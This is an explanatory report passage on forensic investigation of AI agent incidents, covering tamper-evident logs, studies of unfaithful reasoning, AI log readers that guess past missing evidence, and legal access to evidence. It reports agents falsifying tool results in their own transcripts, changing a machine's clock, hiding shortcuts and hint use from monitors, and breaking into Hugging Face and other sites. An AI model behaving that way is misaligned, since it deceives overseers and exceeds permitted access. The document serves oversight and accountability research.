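Companies should then publish how often the behaviour recurred, the number of runs, and every edit they tried, including those that made no difference. Otherwise readers can't tell a successful prediction from the one edit in twenty that worked by chance. For the refund, a few figures would be enough: 12 refunds in 200 runs with the suspect sentence, one in 200 without it, and perhaps 11 in 200 with only the surname changed, all on the same dated version of the model.

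## Whether the record can be trusted

Reruns like these depend on the saved text, which somebody may have altered since the refund. Even if nobody has, the model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it issued the refund. Many transcripts are also now too long for people to read, so the investigator may have to rely on an AI system, which could misread them.

### Altered records

Somebody who can edit a log entry can usually replace its hash as well. A hash chain makes this harder, because the software includes each entry's hash when it calculates the next one. Suppose the refund left three entries. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters:

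```
1  lookup_order  order=A-1044  delivery=signed   hash(entry 1)        = 8c41
2  issue_refund  order=A-1044  approval=none     hash(entry 2 + 8c41) = e07b
3  payment       order=A-1044  amount=240.00     hash(entry 3 + e07b) = 35da
```

Suppose a manager tries to hide the missing approval by changing "none" to "staff" in entry 2. The new text gives a different hash, say 91f6, which doesn't match the stored e07b. If he replaces the stored hash too, entry 3's hash no longer matches, because the software calculated it from e07b. He then has to recalculate entry 3's hash, which becomes c2d8.

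He can do this for every later entry, and a computer could do a million of them in about a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody keeps a recent hash where he can't reach it. If the shop emails the latest hash to its outside accountants every hour, they will have 35da, but his log will end in c2d8. The email would also expose him if he deleted entry 3, which would leave a valid chain of two entries. He could still change anything logged since the last email without being caught.

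The entries in an unbroken chain may still have been false when the software wrote them. If a bug had made the order lookup return a blank delivery field, the chain would preserve the blank. If the agent wrote its own log and recorded an approval that nobody gave, the chain would preserve that too. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified tool results in their own transcripts, and hashing those transcripts afterwards would only have protected the false versions. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent tracing accordingly treats how software produces a record and how that record is protected against modification as separate attributes.

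Records should therefore come from software that the agent can't control. The support agent can only call a few tools, so it probably couldn't edit a log. A coding agent that can run commands might be able to, especially if its log is a file on the same machine. Timestamps may be wrong too. During training, one of OpenAI's agents took control of its machine and changed the time.

A gateway between the agent and its tools can keep a safer record by copying each request and reply to a separate server, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them. The gateway should save each reply before passing it to the agent. The shop can then compare this copy with the agent framework's log. If the log contains an approval that is missing from the copy, the investigator knows to examine how that approval got into the log.

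### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

None of this makes the model's reasoning any more truthful. At Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models mention what influenced them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their experiment and repeats it with other models. It works like this:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
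2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, they take it that the hint influenced the answer.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

There were six kinds of hint. Three were fairly innocent: a remark that the user favoured a particular answer, a visual pattern that marked the answer, and an earlier reply in which the model had apparently chosen it. The other three put the answer in the question's metadata, in code for grading the test, and in a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to it.

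Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable Chinese model, did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced it. Training that rewarded correct answers made the models mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

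Young tested 12 downloadable models on 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. When a hint influenced an answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, so even the best model left it out in about one case in ten. All 12 acknowledged such hints more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. The company and training method predicted a model's rate better than its size did.

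Young also searched for words that acknowledged a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. He thinks the models recognised the influence and suppressed it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, a shop whose provider withholds the raw reasoning has only the answers to investigate, so it will miss most of the acknowledgements.

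These percentages may slightly exaggerate the problem. A model might have reached the hinted answer on a second attempt even without the hint, in which case it had nothing to acknowledge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a model can leave out an influence without giving a false account.

That distinction may not matter to an investigator, because the cause is missing from the transcript in both cases. The cause can also be missing when nobody has planted a hint. Karvonen and colleagues found a case where a model's background knowledge overrode a user's explicit request and the reasoning didn't show it. They also cite earlier work in which models answered "Yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and whether Y was greater than X. The models had argued for each answer, so at least one argument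 was a rationalisation.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can make this worse without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

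Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features suggesting shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it was improving. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

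This was a small run that contributed to no released model, and Google analysed it afterwards. But in a comparable run where the scoring could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

An investigator therefore also needs to know how the provider trained the model. If training had penalized the support agent's model for writing about ignoring rules, the investigator could conclude very little from the absence of such a sentence before the refund.

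Training may also make reasoning more useful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own output, without penalising any particular content. Monitoring improved for all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after other training. One of them had learned to hide things from a monitor, so the damage may be partly reversible. But reasoning can predict an action without identifying its cause. For example, "The customer is upset, so I will pay" would predict the refund even if an altered policy page had caused it.

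### When the model has to write things down

METR thinks the hint experiments make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A hint such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A" is so simple that a model can use it without writing out any reasoning. But a model planning sabotage probably needs to work through several steps in writing, as a person might need paper for a long multiplication.

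METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this by altering an earlier version of Anthropic's experiment. METR used maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, and required whole-number answers so that guessing was impractical. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer 4,056 as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase, which a model can hardly work out without writing something down. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the model plausibly hid what it was doing.

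METR also asked another model to decide from the reasoning whether a clue had been involved. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one. The detection rate was still about 99% for the easiest clues, because it is fairly easy to notice when a model suddenly produces the answer to a problem it can't solve. The false alarms would matter more in practice. At the same rate, the shop would have to check 190 wrongly flagged tickets out of every 5,000.

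METR counted reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. One of METR's invented examples meets this standard even though the model writes that it saw the calculation in a dream. The standard is reasonable for a monitor, which only has to detect that something is wrong. It is less suitable for forensics, because an investigator needs to know whether the calculation came from the ticket, the policy page or somewhere else. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

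Later experiments that alter a model's reasoning support METR's main point. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and finds that whether they carry through to the rest of its work depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to move a log file that might be locked. In some versions, the lock changed partway through. Without written reasoning, the model tended to act on the old state, moving the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and only four where it was now unlocked. When the researchers supplied reasoning written for the opposite situation, the model's action largely followed that reasoning.

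But the action didn't depend on every sentence in the reasoning. When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the model changed its action in just one pair of cases. It seems to have followed the conclusion and the plan instead. So an investigator who finds a false statement in the reasoning can't assume that it caused the action.

The agent's conclusion may not follow from its reasoning either. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own arguments. If the support agent noted the signed delivery, recalled the rule and then decided to pay, the cause could be poor inference rather than a hidden motive.

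The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to coordinate over several days, so their written reasoning was probably more informative than most. The reasoning in the refund case is probably less informative than most, because reading a short ticket and approving a payment is simple enough that a capable model could do it without writing anything down.

The number of such tasks is likely to grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing if initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. METR's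 result may therefore be a poor guide to a model released next year, though it may well be right for the models METR tested in 2025.

### AI systems that read the logs

Even honest reasoning is of little use if the reader misreads it. AI analysts made serious mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, but nobody had a complete answer key for counting them. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test with a complete answer key in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*.

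They used saved runs from a simulated bank, where agents paid bills and made transfers. Before each action, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it was relying on, using labels such as "in-3". The researchers picked one value from each of 64 runs, usually something like an account number, and had two AI readers, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer three questions about it:

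- Did the value appear in the user's request?
- Which earlier records contained it?
- Which of those records had the agent cited?

Readers could also answer that there wasn't enough evidence, and sometimes that was the only correct answer. The researchers had worked out the correct answers mechanically from the complete records, then withheld parts of those records from the readers.

#### A right answer without the evidence

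In one run, the agent opened a bill that contained the recipient's account number. It then sent money to that account and cited "in-3" as its basis for the payment. Sonnet received the tool log and the agent's explanation, but not the table showing which record each label referred to. Sonnet answered that the agent had cited the bill.

Sonnet's answer was correct. The missing table linked "in-3" to the bill, and Sonnet gave the same answer when it received the table. But it couldn't have confirmed this the first time. The label could have referred to the user's request, which Sonnet hadn't seen and which might have contained the same account number. In a real dispute, the label's source would show whether the customer had chosen the recipient or the agent had taken it from a document that somebody else supplied.

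An ordinary accuracy score would give Sonnet full marks both times. Yun and colleagues instead scored whether the evidence supported each answer. The table was necessary in 28 of the 64 runs:

| Reader | Label table | Correct and supported | Rightly declined to answer | Unsupported | Unsupported but happened to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Withheld | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
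| Sonnet | Withheld | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The last column counts answers that are also in the column before it. Luna's remaining two answers with the table were wrong in other ways.

Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 runs, but it hardly ever reported that a link was missing. It guessed instead, and 22 of its 26 guesses were right. That accuracy makes the guessing harder to notice and arguably more dangerous, because an investigator who checks a few answers against the full record may conclude that Sonnet is reliable.

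A second AI reader wouldn't necessarily help, since in 11 runs Luna and Sonnet gave the same correct answer without the evidence for it. Each reader also got 15 of the 64 citation questions wrong when it had the table, so the missing table didn't account for all the errors. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels got all 64 right, with or without the table, because it declined to answer whenever the link was missing.

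This small experiment used one simulated bank, and the researchers removed the tables themselves, so it doesn't tell us how often real logs lack them. They also ran both readers with reasoning switched off. Newer models that reason before answering might do better, but it would take a similar test to find out. The experiment had no human comparison, and a tired investigator might have made the same guess about the bill.

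Log readers also have to make judgements that no simple program can check. In earlier work, Young found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave estimates of how often models acknowledged hints that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, the measured rate at which agents contradicted themselves differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers took the decision from an explicit label or had software look for the last matching phrase. An investigator who reports that an agent "ignored its own reasoning" in 10% of runs should explain how she counted them.

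A ticket that manipulated the support agent might also manipulate an AI investigator that reads it. That investigator should have no tools that can change anything, and ordinary software should check its quotations against the saved text.

### What would settle each doubt

An outsider can check whether anyone altered the shop's log by recalculating the hash chain and comparing the result with a hash that someone else has held since the day of the refund. Checking whether the entries were true when written is harder, because she would also have to compare them with records the agent couldn't alter, such as the courier's own delivery record. The shop could test its logging beforehand by giving a security tester the agent's permissions and asking him to change an entry undetected.

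Establishing what drove the refund takes an experiment, because a closer reading of the reasoning can't show it. If the model wrote that a manager had approved the payment, the provider could rewrite that passage, including the conclusion drawn from it, and let the model continue from there a few hundred times. The passage mattered if the model usually stopped paying, but probably had little effect if it paid anyway. The shop generally can't run this test without the raw reasoning, so it has to edit the ticket instead. The provider should also disclose whether training ever rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning, since nobody outside the company can find that out.

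Investigators should test an AI reader on transcripts where they already know the answer, including some that lack the decisive record. A reader that never declines to answer fails the test, even if its guesses are often right. In the real investigation, the reader should attach the exact log entry to every finding, and a person should check a random sample. Even if the entries support all 60 findings in a sample, as many as 5% of all findings could still be unsupported. Any finding that depends on a missing record should stay marked as unresolved, even if everyone is fairly sure what the record would have shown.

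## Who holds the evidence and who may examine it

A record missing from the shop's files may exist elsewhere. The provider may still have the model's raw reasoning, and the courier has the original delivery record. Neither has to hand it over on request, and the provider has a reason not to, because a finding that its own training caused the refund would give the shop grounds for a claim.

| Party | What it usually holds | What it can establish alone | What it can't |
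|---|---|---|---|
| Business using the model | Application logs, prompts, document store, tool settings | What the agent did, and often whether a change to its input changes its behaviour | Whether training or an update was at fault |
| Model provider | Weights, training data, change log, raw reasoning if kept | Whether an update changed the model's behaviour | What the customer's documents and tools contained that day |
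| Victim of an attack | Traces on its own systems | What the attacker did there | Whose agent it was and why it attacked |
| Regulator | Outputs, plus anything it can persuade or force others to supply | That a harmful pattern exists | Which component caused it |

Hugging Face was in the third position when it announced its break-in. OpenAI had unusually complete evidence because it had trained the models, run the agents and kept their reasoning. Most incidents will probably be more like the refund case, where the evidence is split between companies with different interests.

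### Why the evidence stays divided

Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for providers to disclose evidence after an incident, so everyone else depends on the provider's cooperation. Disclosure is difficult because a provider's records contain trade secrets and other customers' private data, and because the provider, its servers and the shop may be in three countries with different rules about what the provider can release.

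Even when a provider cooperates, its findings still need to be checked. In the invented case of the financial firm, the provider blamed its own training data, which makes its finding easier to believe. If the provider had cleared its model instead, the firm could not have tested that conclusion.

The shop also can't prove which model it used. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing tool model version attestation. It would be a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. A provider could offer a simple form of this by returning a signed receipt with every response. For the refund call, it might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

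```
run       7f3c, step 2    14:02:11
model     large-0114      hash of weights = 5be0
settings  temperature 1.0, seed 88121
input     hash = 19ac
output    hash = d377
signed    model provider
```

The shop would save the receipt with its log. After an incident, an investigator at the provider's offices could hash the stored weights and compare the result with 5be0. A mismatch would show that the stored weights were not the ones named on the receipt. The signature would prevent the shop from altering the receipt and make it hard for the provider to deny issuing it. But the provider could still have signed a false statement about which weights it was running. To rule that out, the server's hardware would have to measure what it had loaded and sign the result, as some server chips already do for ordinary software.

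Ezell and colleagues suggest what investigators should receive automatically and what they should be able to request:

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators who ask |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component |
| The system | Exact version, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training details, change logs and, if the incident is serious enough, scaffolding code and access to the model |
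| Tools | Name, version, instructions and permitted actions | What the agent did with each tool, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

A company could provide access to the model at its own offices or through a specially built interface without giving up control of the weights. Ezell and colleagues also explain that public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which seldom include logs. Two crashes by the same self-driving car could look identical in such a database, even if one followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign.

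### METR's terms at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what a company may agree to when no law sets the terms. Wijk and colleagues settled theirs with OpenAI on 29 July 2026:

- They would answer seven questions, about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the benchmark. OpenAI had asked for the last one.
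- They would cover 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the renewed takeover of OpenAI's package server on 19 July.
- METR would take no payment, though it accepted free computing credits.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms.

OpenAI also limited how much of the model's raw reasoning the investigators could quote publicly. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. The published report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

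Wijk and colleagues say they accepted these conditions because METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about misbehaving models. They say these concerns affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" because OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions openly and supplied more data when they asked.

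Voluntary cooperation had already been useful in May. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information. The resulting report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

Critics of the OpenAI investigation thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. They also argued that investigators can't be independent of a company if they need its goodwill to be invited back. One critic wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, and suggested requiring this by law after sufficiently serious incidents.

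The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand records and choose its own questions. An aircraft's manufacturer usually takes part in the investigation because its engineers know the aircraft best, but the Board writes the conclusions. American law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to be guarded. The Board also publishes much of its evidence, which later allowed researchers to reclassify the file on the 2018 Uber crash. Outsiders have no comparable way to reread the 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI.

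OpenAI doesn't seem to have used its right to redact to protect its version of events, since the published report contradicts the company about the agents' main motive. The objection to the scope is stronger, because the agreement excluded the questions on which the company had the most to lose: how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

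### Investigating from public traces

Outsiders with no agreement with a company can still study the traces its agents leave on public websites. *Incident Investigations*, from the non-profit research organisation Transluce, lists five such inquiries from September and October 2026. Transluce found early hacking attempts by agents on urlquery.net, a service that inspects web addresses. It then found agents that appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from American and Canadian government websites.

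In another case, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. One agent split its code across 42 web addresses. Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown both in this case and for a series of searches through historical newspapers. In a fifth case, it could name the models, which included Grok 4.5 and GLM 5.2. They tried to get past checks meant to block bots, but Transluce could not establish that any succeeded.

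These limits are hard to avoid. A website may record each request and the network address it came from, but an ordinary request doesn't identify the model that sent it, and the address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. A provider that kept transcripts could search them for the 42 web addresses and might find the run within minutes, but outsiders have no standard way to make the provider do this.

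### What companies must report

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One, in Article 55, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must normally report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and major disruption to critical infrastructure. Article 26 requires businesses that use these systems to inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents.

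Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This rule would be very useful to investigators. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the regulator lost its chance to examine the original model because of such an alteration. However, the article will probably have little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

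Neither duty would cover the refund. A serious incident under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption to critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to investigate general-purpose models itself and enforce the rules on them. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

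OpenAI and Anthropic are the first test of these powers. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

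The Commission may not have the authority to go further. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents were being tested when they broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI's unreleased research model seems to fit the exemption better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. If the exemption covers both, the Commission may be unable to compel evidence about some of the most serious agent incidents so far.

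The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies California, New York and Illinois as US states that have enacted incident-reporting laws for the most advanced models. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law, as signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours.

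But SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, as Pho (2026) points out in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, loss of control over a model is reportable only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI had opposed the law, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted a stronger version by August. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California was still deciding how to implement the law.

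All these reports go to public authorities, so a victim such as Hugging Face might never see one about its own case.

### Evidence in court

A lawsuit gives victims and states another way to get evidence, because American courts can order each side to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but doesn't yet claim to have proof.

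California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson calls the company's response extensive and transparent and says it will keep sharing information with the state, according to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident* (Farrell, 2026).

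An earlier suit may not depend on explaining the agents' motives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the legal group LASST relies on a California law that took effect in January and prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the court accepts this approach, evidence of what the agents did and who ran them could matter more than why they did it. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

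Discovery has limits too. *Investigating AI Incidents and Misconduct* (2026), from the consulting firm BRG, advises companies to involve lawyers before collecting any data, since the findings of a lawyer-led investigation are more likely to stay confidential. This protection generally covers the lawyers' advice and the analysis done for them, but not logs that already existed. The shop might therefore obtain the provider's records of the refund but still have to pay its own expert to interpret them.

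#### Logs, reasoning and AI analysis

American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. Courts have usually held that a record produced entirely by a machine is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. Whoever offers the record must still show that it is genuine and came from a process that gives accurate results. A qualified person can often certify this in writing, and can use hashes to show that a copy matches the original. The refund log would probably be admissible on that basis.

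A model's written reasoning might also qualify as machine output, but it would be good evidence only that the model wrote those words. The other side could call an expert to describe the experiments in which models' written reasoning left out what had influenced them.

An AI system's analysis of the log is closer to an expert's opinion. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would hold such machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony when no human expert presents it. Under the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027. An analysis in which the AI system guessed at missing links would have trouble meeting the reliability standard, even if most of the guesses were right.

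Courts can also trust machines too much. In England, a legal presumption that computers work properly helped the Post Office use records from its faulty Horizon accounting software to convict hundreds of people who ran its branches. The defendants couldn't easily challenge the records because the Post Office and its supplier held the information about the faults. A customer disputing an AI company's logs could be in much the same position.

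#### What an expert could claim

If the refund case went to court, the shop's expert could use the logs and the saved context window to testify that the agent paid without staff approval. If she had rerun the ticket on the same version of the model, she could add that refunds fell from 6% to 0.5% when she removed the suspect sentence. She couldn't say whether training had made the model unusually easy to persuade.

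The provider's expert could compare the model with earlier versions and look for training examples that might have encouraged the refund. The expert would have more evidence than anyone else, but would also have to defend methods whose error rates in real incidents are largely unknown.

An expert who had only the agent's outputs could show that it often made improper refunds, but not why. If he built a substitute model to find the cause, he would have no established way to calculate how much its behaviour might differ from the original's. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore recommend stating a separate level of confidence for each claim. A court could then accept that the agent broke the shop's rule without accepting a weak theory about its training.

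### What would settle the dispute over access

METR worries that harsh treatment will make companies share less, while its critics think voluntary access leaves out what matters most. The California lawsuit may provide some evidence. If discovery produces important facts that METR could not see under its agreement with OpenAI, the critics will have a much stronger case. A settlement before discovery would leave the question unresolved.

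Incident counts could also help, preferably by taking incidents that outsiders found independently and checking how many the companies had already disclosed. If Transluce found 20 incidents and the companies had already disclosed 15 of them, that would suggest fairly good voluntary reporting, at least of incidents visible from outside. The companies would need to help identify whose agents were involved. Simply comparing incident counts before and after a new law would be misleading because the number of agents is growing.

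The most direct test would be to investigate the same incident twice. One team would work on METR's terms. The other would choose its own questions and dates, have access to the models, and let an independent reviewer decide what to redact. If the second team found nothing important that the first had missed, there would be much less reason to compel access. OpenAI says it encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in and does not say it deleted the model, so the company may still be able to run this test on that incident.
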